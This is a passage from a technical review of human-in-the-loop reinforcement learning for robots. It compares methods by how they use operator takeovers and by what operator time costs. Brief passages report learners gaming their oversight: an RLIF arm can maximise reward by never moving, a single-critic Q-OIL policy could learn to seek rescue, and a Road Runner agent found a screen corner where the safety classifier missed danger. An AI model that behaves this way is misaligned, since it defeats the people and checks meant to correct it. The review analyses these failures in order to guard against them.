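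The test favoured RLIF because a separate value function decided when the simulated expert should step in, and its judgement could be much better than the expert's own control of the robot. This represents an operator who can't do the task but reliably recognises when the robot is doing it badly. RLIF's results got worse as the researchers made the value function less accurate.

Their theory expresses the same dependence. The finished policy falls short of the best one by at most

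min{V* − V_judge, V* − V_expert} + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the total reward of the best policy, V_judge is the total for the policy behind the judge's decisions, and V_expert is the total for the expert's own driving. The margin δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the expert steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from either the judge's policy or the expert. If the best policy earns 100, the judge's policy earns 90 and the expert earns 50, the first term is 100 − 90 = 10. DAgger learns only from the expert, so its first term is 100 − 50 = 50.

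On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in 20 minutes, including resets and computation, to insert a peg on every attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

RLIF has a weakness if the operator steps in only to prevent harm. An arm that never moves never triggers a takeover, so it earns 0, the highest reward available. Doing the task earns more than staying still only if the operator also takes over when the robot makes no progress.

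### HIL-SERL's training loop

HIL-SERL, the system behind the USB study, learns from both the operator's actions and a reward for completing the task. Training begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, which the software stores in a demonstration buffer. A second buffer, the RL buffer, collects everything that happens once the robot starts practising. The software also copies the operator's takeovers, but not the policy's own interactions, into the demonstration buffer. Every training batch draws equally from the two buffers.

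This makes the learner revisit takeovers far more often than its own actions. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 interactions from demonstrations and 2,500 from takeovers, and the RL buffer holds 20,000 interactions, including the same 2,500 from takeovers. The learner then draws each takeover interaction five times as often as one of the policy's own. Takeovers make up almost a third of each batch, although they are only an eighth of the RL buffer.

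In HIL-SERL, a takeover improves the policy only if the learner's value estimates show that it led to success, and a quick success counts for more than a slow one. The policy gets no reward for resembling the operator. The table shows how each method uses the USB attempt and omits HIL-SERL's small penalty for using the gripper.

| Method | 40 good interactions | 15 against the edge | 20 by the operator | Last 10 |
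|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignores | Ignores | Copies | Ignores |
| Sirius | Copies, low weight | Leaves out | Copies, high weight | Copies, low weight |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward 0, then −1 at the end | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
| HIL-SERL | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 0, revisits more often | Reward 1 at the end |

The operator's share of control fell as the policies improved. Early takeovers were long, because the policy could do little by itself, and later ones corrected small mistakes. By the end of training, the intervention rate had reached 0% on the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, while HG-DAgger's rate didn't fall steadily.

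HIL-SERL's final policies succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation, and took 5.4 seconds per attempt instead of 9.6. The imitation method was HG-DAgger on every task except whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. Those movements were too fast for the operator to correct usefully, so on those two tasks the researchers used only demonstrations for both methods.

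Another laboratory needed much more help from its operator. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran HIL-SERL on five tasks as a baseline for their own system, which automates most takeovers. The operator controlled 54% of the training steps on average, and the finished policies succeeded 84% of the time. On the hardest task for HIL-SERL, folding a towel, the operator controlled 77% of the steps and the policy succeeded 75% of the time. The operator's shares are averages over training, so they don't contradict an intervention rate that ends at zero.

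How far the intervention rate falls depends partly on where it starts. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA's rate was higher than Sirius's in the first round, because of a feature that rewinds the robot, so it had more room to fall.

### When people take over, and how well they steer

Researchers often test these methods on simulated operators that typically step in when the robot takes a bad action and then steer well. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked both assumptions against real people in *Q-OIL*. Eight participants who had steered robots before each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 interactions, with people in control for about 40,000.

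The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's actions. Individual actions looked about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but people took over after recent progress, measured as the change in estimated value over the last few interactions, had flattened or fallen.

The researchers turned this into a model of when a person steps in. In the best-fitting version, a takeover became likely once the estimated value had dropped by more than 0.158 over nine interactions, so a lack of progress alone was not enough. On data held back for testing, the model detected 61% of the takeover steps, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were takeovers. A model based on single bad actions, the usual assumption, did worse, at 45% and 11%. Progress therefore explains the timing of takeovers better than single bad actions do, but most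 of the timing remains unexplained.

The instructions may explain part of the finding. The study protocol had participants step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and a simulated arm can't hurt anyone. The results therefore describe takeovers meant to keep the task on track, and provide little evidence of how people behave when a real arm swings towards someone's leg.

The corrections varied in quality. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeover segments, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took control. On average, an action during a takeover led to a route 3.16 times as long as the best one available, compared with 1.91 times for actions in demonstrations.

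These figures may understate the quality of the human corrections. The estimates reflect how the reference policy does the task, but a sparse reward allows several good ways to do it. If that policy grasps an object from the left, a person who approaches from the right may score badly despite doing nothing wrong. The person also couldn't see what the robot was about to do, so a sensible correction could still conflict with it. Either way, a learner that copies every correction ends up with a mixture of strategies.

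### Q-OIL's two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that human takeovers are better used to guide exploration than as actions to imitate. Q-OIL adds a small bonus b to every interaction in which the person is in control. This raises the estimated value of the person's actions, so the policy tries similar ones and learns from the task reward whether they work.

With a single critic, the bonus would spread backwards like any other reward and could raise the value of the mistakes that made the person step in. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the action just before the takeover could gain 0.099, and an action ten interactions earlier about 0.09.

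The policy could also learn to seek rescue. Suppose someone helps for one interaction in every ten, and this continues for a very long attempt. The bonuses are then worth

0.1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 1.05,

which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. A robot that repeatedly gets stuck would score higher than one that does its job.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics on different targets:

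Task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The task target and the optimistic target both use the task critic to value the next state, so the bonus raises the value of the person's action but not the value of earlier actions. If the person's action leads to a state that the task critic values at 0.6, the task target is 0.594 and the optimistic target is 0.694. The policy learns from the optimistic critic and also, with a small weight of 0.1, learns to copy the corrections.

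In a toy 20 × 20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With two critics, values rose smoothly towards the goal. On simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

The bonus should shrink by itself, because takeovers become a smaller share of the stored data as people step in less. But it won't disappear in a short run. If people control 2,000 of the first 5,000 interactions and none after that, takeovers still make up a fifth of the data at interaction 10,000, where the real-robot training stopped.

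Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed less help than the other methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 interactions. HIL-SERL's own insertion runs had lasted 21,000 to 50,000 interactions, so this result shows that Q-OIL learns faster but doesn't show that HIL-SERL can't learn. On three tasks with a real arm and one operator, the researchers report that Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than the other methods' and that it needed almost 30% less human effort.

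The most informative comparison used a two-armed robot and a large pretrained policy. The other method also combined reward learning with light copying, but without the bonus.

| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without the bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

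The pouring figures come from only ten test attempts per method, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But on both tasks, the method that received less help produced the better policy.

### Copying only where the operator is consistent

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SiLRI, another method that allows for poor corrections. It sets how closely the policy should follow the operator separately for each state. One of the paper's tasks was to pick up a decorative Chinese knot and hang it on a small hook. In 20 demonstrations, the operator picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but the movements near the hook varied widely.

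SiLRI trains a network on the demonstrations and takeovers to estimate the operator's average action in a state, β(s), and how much the operator's actions vary there. The policy π is then trained to minimize

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²]/(1 + λ(s)).

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second favours staying close to the operator's actions. Another network adjusts the second term's weight, λ(s). It raises λ when the policy's actions differ from the operator's by more than the operator's own actions vary, and otherwise lowers it towards zero. λ tends to be high early in training, when the value estimates are still inaccurate, and to fall later. The second term has two thirds of the total weight at λ = 2 and less than a quarter at 0.3. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and settled around 0.3.

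Consistency is an imperfect sign of skill. SiLRI treats an operator who makes the same mistake every time as reliable, and one who alternates between two good methods as uncertain. The reward can correct the policy in both cases, but it does so more slowly if λ is high.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight real tasks. On the cabinet task, it reached about 90% success after 15 minutes, while HIL-SERL took 20 minutes longer. HG-DAgger often did best in the first ten minutes, because a policy can learn by copying before it has found any reward, but its performance then became unstable. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate during training fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached a steady 100% after an hour.

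The researchers also moved the objects during the final tests, with 15 trials per figure.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Closing a bin that moves | 7% | 33% | 93% |
| Hanging a knot | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Hanging a knot that moves | 27% | 0% | 53% |

HIL-SERL scored 0% on the knot but had perfect results in the earlier study. Zhao and colleagues let objects move by up to 30 centimetres in each direction and left the gripper free to rotate, whereas earlier experiments had typically kept movement below 10 centimetres. This gave HIL-SERL far more to explore than it could manage in 65 minutes.

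### When the operator should hold back

Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected training. Stepping in at every small mistake made the policy rely on help and slowed its learning. They therefore gave the operator a procedure:

1. Take over for the whole of the first three to five episodes and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until the episode times out.
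3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, where the error first begins.
4. If it fails five episodes in a row, complete the next episode for it.

The operator's demonstrations in the opening episodes give the learner successes to build on. Waiting before demonstrating again lets the learner see where its own mistakes lead, which an early correction would hide. But waiting takes robot time. On the knot task, where each episode can run to 200 interactions, five failures can use 1,000 interactions before the operator's next demonstration.

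The researchers used the procedure for every method, so their results don't show how much it helped. They also admit that operators can't follow it strictly. From experience, HIL-SERL's developers similarly advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

### Takeovers for safety and takeovers for progress

An operator can wait while an arm searches in the wrong corner, but not while it moves towards a person, so the procedure's second step needs another safeguard. Zhao and colleagues confined the gripper to a box, which measured only 7 by 11 by 13 centimetres for the USB task. The box protects everything outside it but not the USB port inside, so an operator would still have to step in before the arm broke the port.

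Takeovers to avoid a collision also provide different information from takeovers to help a stuck arm. The timing of a takeover to avoid a collision shows that the approach was dangerous, but the action may be only a hard stop. Helping a stuck arm demonstrates a possible way forward, though when the person steps in may depend as much on their patience as on the robot's mistake.

RLIF suits safety takeovers because its penalty discourages the actions that lead to them. HG-DAgger would copy the person's hard stop, and Q-OIL would add a bonus for it. Neither Q-OIL nor HIL-SERL would penalize the actions that led to the stop, because the person prevented the accident and the task reward therefore doesn't reflect it. The policy could keep heading for the same near miss and depend on someone to stop it.

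RLIF's penalty is less reliable for progress takeovers. An impatient operator can make a slow but sound approach look bad, much as rain made outdoor trips look worthless to the warehouse robot. Q-OIL's bonus does less harm in these cases because the task reward can outweigh it.

These systems record who was in control but not why. A second button, or a label added afterwards, would let the software penalize the behavior that led to a safety takeover and treat a progress takeover as a suggestion.

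### Do takeovers always speed up learning?

The best evidence that takeovers help comes from experiments that train without them. Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL without corrections but with 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory-card task, and from 100% to 0% on a two-armed task, fitting a panel to a car dashboard. Lin and colleagues' unassisted learner also scored 0% on both tasks where they tried it.

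But takeovers aren't always necessary, since the pan-flipping policy reached 100% success without any. Comparing some help with none also doesn't show that more help is better. None of these studies varied the number of takeovers while holding everything else fixed, so the case against frequent takeovers rests mostly on operators' experience and indirect results.

Too many takeovers leave the finished policy short of practice. Its training data show how the person succeeds but include little of what follows the policy's own errors, which it will have to handle alone. Luo and colleagues warn especially against long takeovers early in training that repeatedly end in success. The learner then overestimates the value of states from which only the person can succeed, and training can become unstable. To ensure the policy gets enough practice, Lin and colleagues set aside periods when it must act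 without help, and lengthen them as it improves.

If operators take over too rarely, the policy may never earn a reward. A robot that gets 1 for a finished insertion and 0 for everything else learns almost nothing from a thousand failures, because they all score the same. The owner pays for the hours of failed attempts and may still end up with a policy that can't do the task.

Poor takeovers do the most damage when the policy has to copy them. Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator each supervise training on a task in which the arm pushes a T-shaped block into place. Doing the task by hand took the skilled operator 99 interactions and the unskilled one 125. After an hour of training, SiLRI's policies averaged about 74% success and varied little between the operators. Policies trained with HG-DAgger, which copies the takeovers, averaged 63%, and the lower end of their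 range was 40%. The study had only two operators, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

Even when a method also learns from a reward, its policy can get worse if copying the operator has a fixed weight. When Zhao and colleagues replaced SiLRI's adjustable λ with a constant 0.5 on the bin-closing task, the policy could work alone after ten minutes, as quickly as with the full method. Its performance then fell as the operator kept adding poor corrections. Removing the copying avoided that decline but delayed learning by about 13 minutes in a 40-minute session.

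## The operator's time and ways to save it

An operator can't take over from a robot without being there, and most of that time goes on watching. Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost. If a person judges every action before the machine carries it out, the total time is

C = t × N,

where t is the time per judgement and N is the number of judgements. At 0.1 seconds each, which they treat as the limit of human speed, three hours buys 108,000 judgements.

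An operator who watches a robot live spends 0.1 seconds per action if the robot acts ten times a second. In the 2.5-hour USB training run, that came to 83 minutes of watching, and the operator probably had to stay close by for the rest.

N counts every action the person watches, whether or not they step in, so a low intervention rate can still require a lot of labour. An operator who controls the arm for 2% of a two-hour session steers for less than two and a half minutes and watches for the rest. Halving the rate saves 72 seconds of steering, but it doesn't shorten the working day unless the operator can look away and do something else.

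### Training a classifier to stand guard

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried to reduce the time a person has to spend watching. They picked three Atari games and defined one kind of event in each as a catastrophe. For about the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the learning program play a slowed-down game, frame by frame. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the program received a penalty.

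Each frame and the person's decision about it became a training example for a classifier. The classifier then took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, while the game ran at full speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
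| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

With nobody watching, the programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking catastrophes didn't visibly slow learning. The blocked program seemed to improve faster, and reached much higher scores, than a version that was penalized for catastrophes but free to cause them.

The unblocked program also never stopped causing catastrophes, because it kept forgetting how bad they were. Even a program that had mastered Pong under the classifier attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. The rate fell to about one in 330 when the researchers froze its learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. So it is too early to stop blocking a program's actions when it first looks safe, at least while it is still learning.

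A classifier can stay on indefinitely and guard more than one learner. The Pong classifier blocked every catastrophe when used with several other programs, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An owner could therefore spread the 4.5 hours over many training runs.

The classifier worked less well at first in Road Runner, where the program could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames, the program found a corner of the screen where the classifier didn't recognise the danger, and deaths rose almost to the rate without a classifier. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This was a fiftyfold reduction from the rate without a classifier, compared with 2.5-fold before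 the corrections.

### Why a careful learner is expensive to guard

A classifier needs examples of catastrophes as well as of safe play, and the person has to sit through everything in between. Saunders and colleagues therefore split N into two parts:

C = t × ρ × N_cat.

The operator's time is t × ρ × N_cat, where t is the time the operator spends on each frame, ρ is the number of frames they watch for each catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of the operator's time.

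That was feasible because the program often entered the forbidden zone at first. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had avoided the zone that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or some 330 eight-hour shifts. An owner might buy prior training in a simulator to make a robot safer, but that training would also make the examples slower to collect.

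Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms. A learner of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee it. At 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take about two and a half years.

Today's robot learners need far fewer interactions, so nobody has to watch an insertion task for a year, but examples of near-accidents are still scarce. If an arm has one near-accident per 10,000 interactions, a run of 50,000 produces five, which is very few for training a classifier.

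*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced both t and N. The person judged only whether the machine was touching the obstacle or had crossed a boundary, which took about 0.1 seconds. Before each action, a learned model of the machine's motion handled the harder task of predicting several steps ahead, and the classifier checked every predicted state.

In one simulated task, a puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step but can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so it takes 13 steps to stop from full speed. The model accounts for this, so the person doesn't need to know about braking distances.

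To collect examples faster, Xu and colleagues hid the collision penalty from the learner, so that it would not quickly start avoiding collisions, and sometimes started it next to the obstacle. Human oversight then took about three hours for the puck and a two-jointed arm, and about five for a four-legged walker. The finished system learned at least as well as a version without the look-ahead, and had far fewer catastrophes on the tasks where danger had to be anticipated.

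All of this happened in simulation, where a collision does no harm. On a real robot, both tricks would mean arranging extra near-misses and trusting a person to intervene in time, every time.

### Steering comes early, watching doesn't

A human operator's share of control usually shrinks as the policy improves. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, measured this on a two-armed robot with a wheeled base. They froze a policy already trained on demonstrations and trained a second policy to add small corrections to its movements. The tasks were putting bread on a plate, sweeping up litter, and carrying bread from one table to another.

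The operator's share of the interactions was roughly 15% to 20% early in training and 0% to 3% near the end. If it fell in a straight line from 20% to 3% over the longest run, which lasted 40 minutes, the operator would have steered for 4.6 minutes in all, including 1.8 in the first ten minutes and 0.5 in the last ten.

The need to watch the robot didn't taper off in the same way. The operator was supposed to step in when failure was imminent but still avoidable, for example when the gripper began to open away from the plate, and could only spot such moments by watching. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that every run needs a supervising operator and that the finished policies aren't reliable enough to work unsupervised around people.

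They also tried to get more out of each correction. Their method trains the value estimates to rank the person's action above the policy's own action in the same state, by adding this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

log(1 + exp(Q_policy − Q_person))

The term is 0.69 when the two estimates are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the estimate for the operator's action is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2, so the penalty is largest when the estimates rank the operator's action lower. The policy never has to copy the operator's movement, so clumsy steering does less harm.

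With this term, average success on the two shorter tasks rose from 85% to 92.5%, or three more successes in 40 attempts, and the operator stepped in less. A version that copied the corrections averaged only 6.7% success across all three tasks, compared with 39.2% for the frozen policy alone, apparently because it overfitted to so few examples.

The human share also leaves out the work before training. People recorded 80 demonstrations for the bread-placing task and 200 for the longest task. If each took 30 seconds, the bread-placing demonstrations would have taken 40 minutes, longer than the 25 minutes of training that followed.

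### Rescuing a stalled arm automatically

In *UniIntervene* (June 2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues present a system that takes over most of the operator's rescues. They argue that attempts that are getting nowhere take up more of the operator's time than dangerous ones. Existing safety filters can't help with stalled attempts, because an arm poking at the edge of a slot may be safe.

UniIntervene works as follows:

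1. Before training, a network learns to estimate progress from recorded attempts. In a successful attempt, progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a failed one, it stays at 0.
2. During training, a second network predicts the result of each action the policy proposes. The system uses this prediction and the recent progress estimates to judge whether the attempt has stalled.
3. If it has, the system searches a memory of earlier trouble spots for the most similar one, and looks up a better state that the robot reached later in that same attempt.
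4. A recovery policy plans eight steps towards that better state. The robot carries them out, and the steps join the training data.
5. The operator can still take over if the robot is in danger or the recovery doesn't work.

The test for a stall covers the last eight steps. If V is the current progress estimate and ΔVᵢ is the change i steps ago, the risk is

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ(0.005 − ΔVᵢ), for i = 0 to 7.

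The system requires progress of at least 0.005 per step, and by the main equations it intervenes once the estimated R reaches zero. Suppose V is 0.3. If V hasn't changed for eight steps, R is about 0.02 and the system intervenes. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step, R is about −0.02 and the policy continues. A single drop of 0.01 after seven such rises gives an R of −0.006, so a brief setback during a regrasp doesn't trigger an intervention.

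On five tasks with a real robot arm, Deng and colleagues compared UniIntervene with HIL-SERL, in which the operator makes every rescue. Average success was 88% with UniIntervene and 81% with HIL-SERL. The operator controlled 14.6% of the steps with UniIntervene, down from 34.3% with HIL-SERL.

The paper's headline 8.6% improvement in success is relative, and the absolute difference is seven percentage points. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials per task, or 100 per method, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. The saving in steering is more convincing because it appeared on all five tasks and the researchers measured it over three training runs.

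UniIntervene moves some of the human work earlier. Someone has to collect the successes and failures used to train the progress estimate, and the memory consists of earlier attempts at the same task. If the robot gets stuck in a way the memory doesn't cover, recovery is less reliable and the operator has to step in.

### One demonstration instead of an operator

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) presents AutoSERL, a system that makes corrections without a human operator. It needs one recorded demonstration and a few geometric rules.

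A window slides along the demonstrated path during each attempt. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system moves it to that point, unless that would move it backwards. If the arm is near the object and has barely advanced along the path for 20 steps, the system returns it to a safe point and replays the demonstration through the moment of contact. Once the policy succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the system switches off all its help.

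The last rule mattered on a drawer-opening task, where a version that never stopped helping reached its best performance after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to reliance on the corrections and to false alarms, since small, careful movements can look like a stall.

The table gives the shortest training time after which each policy succeeded in 50 attempts out of 50.

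| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL, with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Inserting a plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Opening a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

AutoSERL matched or beat the operator on five of the six tasks. But the objects and the arm started in the same place every time, which suits a system built around a single path. People also labelled the successes by hand, so training still needed someone's attention.

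It did less well in a later test by another laboratory. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues compared AutoSERL, HIL-SERL and UniIntervene with a successor, UniIntervene++, and let an operator step in where the automatic help failed. Two of their five tasks differed from those in the June study.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
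| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

With AutoSERL, humans performed only 0.1% of the steps in tube insertion but a third of those in towel folding. In a task that involved moving a ring, the gripper sometimes closed without grasping the ring. AutoSERL then guided the empty gripper back to the demonstrated path, because its rules didn't include opening the gripper and trying again.

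In this test, UniIntervene lost its seven-point lead over HIL-SERL in success rate but still needed less steering from the operator. The operator's habits may explain some of that difference. On whiteboard wiping, which both studies included, HIL-SERL's operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in June and 63.1% in October. UniIntervene's figure was 10.9% both times, so the researchers may have reused the earlier measurement. Because the operator's share can double on the same task, it is an unreliable measure for comparing methods. Gong and colleagues sensibly kept their operator from knowing which method was training.

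### Moving the work from operators to engineers

UniIntervene++ chooses among three sources of action: the learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that combines movements, gripper commands and pauses based on where the cameras locate the objects. A scheduler learns during training which of the three works best in each situation, and receives a small penalty whenever it selects the controller or the program.

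The operator had little left to do. On the ring task, the longest at 131 minutes and about 82,000 steps, the operator controlled 0.3% of the steps, or around 25 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the operator controlled 39% of the steps on the same task.

Something other than the policy still controlled the robot for 56% of training steps on average, and nearly all of that help was automatic. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% early in training to 91% by the end, when it succeeded in 88% of test attempts without help.

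The task-specific program did much of what the operator used to do. When the researchers removed it and allowed no human corrections, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Without the path-following controller, success fell only to about 50%. So an engineer has to write a program that can recover from an empty grasp or a badly folded towel, and Lin and colleagues don't count the engineer's hours in the 0.8%. For one robot learning one task, an operator with a SpaceMouse might well cost less than writing the program. The program is worth writing when the owner trains many robots or retrains the same one often.

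It also isn't clear that the operator could leave, even with only 25 seconds of steering to do. The remaining takeovers came mostly early in training, when the policy could put the arm in an unsafe state and the operator was the safeguard. If someone has to be ready for those moments, the owner still pays for 131 minutes of their time.

### When a robot should call for help

The owner saves that time only if the operator can leave and the robot can call them back. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the operator take breaks while the learner is far from danger or in a region where the classifier has proved reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge, the operator could come back when the learner was about to enter a new room. ThriftyDAgger, an imitation-learning method that Lin and colleagues cite, uses similar signals: how unfamiliar the situation is and how risky it looks.

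To prevent accidents, such a rule must never miss a danger. Saunders and colleagues require it either to block every new kind of catastrophe or to make sure that a person is watching. To avoid misses, the designer has to accept false alarms. Suppose an arm meets five real dangers in 50,000 interactions, and the alarm goes off in 1% of the safe ones. The operator then gets about 500 false calls, one for every ten seconds of robot time, so leaving the robot saves the operator little time.

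One way to save the operator's time is to let the robot wait. Saunders and colleagues propose that the software block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and send it to a person, who can judge it later. That could work for an arm holding a plug above a socket, but not for a humanoid in mid-stride or any other machine that can't safely stay still.

Operators can respond less promptly to calls about a lack of progress, because a late answer wastes only robot time, but the alarm still has to detect the problem. In the June study, Deng and colleagues also tested a system that looks for visible signs of failure. Its F1 score, which would be 1 with no misses or false alarms, was 0.33 on inserting a memory card, where a card that has just missed the slot looks much like one that is in. UniIntervene's alarm scored 0.88 across the memory card task and a simpler picking task. The labels used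 to train that alarm came from rules applied to UniIntervene's own progress estimates, so if the researchers scored both systems against those labels, the comparison favours UniIntervene.

### One operator, several robots

If a robot can call for help and wait for it, one person can look after several. The simplest estimate of the operator's workload is the number of robots times the share of time each one needs help. Five robots that each need help 20% of the time take up all of one operator's time. If each needs help only 3% of the time, one operator could in theory handle 33.

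The real number is smaller because robots sometimes have to wait for help. If ten robots each need help 3% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 3.5% of the time. If five robots each need help 15% of the time, this happens 16% of the time, although the operator's average load is only 75%. Waiting robots collect no data, so their waiting time counts toward R, the time lost per stop.

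The owner can also stagger the training runs. Five robots that start together all need the most help in the first ten minutes. If they start at different times, one robot that has just started can share the operator with four that are nearly finished.

The shares in these studies come from operators who were already watching one robot and knew what it had just done. An operator who turns from another robot first has to work out what has gone wrong. If that takes ten seconds and the takeover lasts two, each call occupies the operator for twelve seconds, and a 3% share of the operator's time becomes 18%. The theoretical limit then falls from 33 robots to five.

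An operator whose attention is divided among several robots also can't be relied on to prevent collisions. Each robot would need its own filter or automatic stop, and the operator would deal with the robots that those systems had halted. The owner then has to pay for these systems as well as for the operator.

### Fatigue and attention

Liu, Yu and colleagues list fatigue, uneven reaction times and labour costs among their reasons for replacing the operator, but they measured none of these. Their comparison with HIL-SERL reports training time but not how the operator's performance changed during a session.

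The mislabelled frames in Road Runner are the closest thing to a measurement. Two of the researchers did the watching, and although they had good reason to pay attention, they mislabelled enough frames to ruin the first classifier. Saunders and colleagues don't say why. The cause may have been tiredness, or just pressing a key a frame too late.

Automation reduces how much the operator has to steer, but it may make monitoring harder. An operator who controls half of the steps is busy and knows what the arm is doing, while one who steers for 25 seconds in two hours has to stay alert with almost nothing to do, and then react before the arm hits something. An owner could check for this by staging a few harmless faults at the beginning and end of a session and timing the operator's responses.

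## How readily to intervene

Whether a person or a program is watching the robot, someone has to decide how much risk justifies stepping in. If only the owner's time is at stake, this is simple arithmetic. Let P be the probability that the attempt ends in damage if the robot carries on, D the cost of that damage, and C the cost of intervening. Carrying on costs P × D on average, so the owner should intervene when

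P × D > C, or equivalently P > C/D.

Suppose a robot loses 180 minutes when its gripper breaks and one minute each time it is stopped. The threshold for stopping it is then a 1/180, or about 0.6%, risk of a break. At that level of risk, 179 out of 180 stops interrupt an attempt that would have gone fine, but the owner loses no more robot time overall than without the stops.

C should also include lost information, because a stop prevents the robot from learning what would have happened next, and it may need extra attempts to find out. If replacing the lost data takes four minutes, C rises to five minutes and the threshold to 2.8%. But if a person takes over and their correction is worth more to the learner than the time it takes, C is negative, and under the rule they should step in even when nothing is at risk.

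The rule also depends on the intervention working. A stop that prevents the damage only half the time has half the expected benefit, so the one-minute stop is worth making only when the chance of damage is above 1.1%.

The arithmetic is not a reasonable guide when a person could get hurt. Suppose an owner counts an injury as a million lost minutes, or almost two years. The threshold for intervening is then a one-in-a-million chance of injury per attempt. A fleet of 100 robots, each making 2,880 ten-second attempts a day, could stay just below that threshold and still injure someone about every three and a half days. Counting an injury as more lost minutes would make injuries rarer, but the owner would still be saving time at the risk of injuring someone else.

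Irreversible damage causes a similar problem even when nobody gets hurt. The rule balances costs over many attempts, which doesn't help an owner who has just destroyed the only prototype. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention on the moments before an irreversible contact and on states the policy has not trained on. Estimates of P are also least reliable in those unfamiliar states.

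### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 moments are dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous moments but also 5% of the safe ones. It will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Dangerous moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Detector stops the robot | 95 | 495 |
| Robot carries on | 5 | 9,405 |

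The detector makes 590 stops, of which 495 (84%) are needless. Whether that is too many depends on how often the dangerous moments behind the other 95 would have broken the gripper. If all of them would have, the stops take 590 minutes and save 17,100 minutes of repairs. If only one in 50 would have, the repairs avoided come to 342 minutes, less than the stops take. The break-even point is about one in 29.

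The same detector becomes worse value as the policy improves. If only 0.1% of moments are dangerous, about 98% of the stops are needless.

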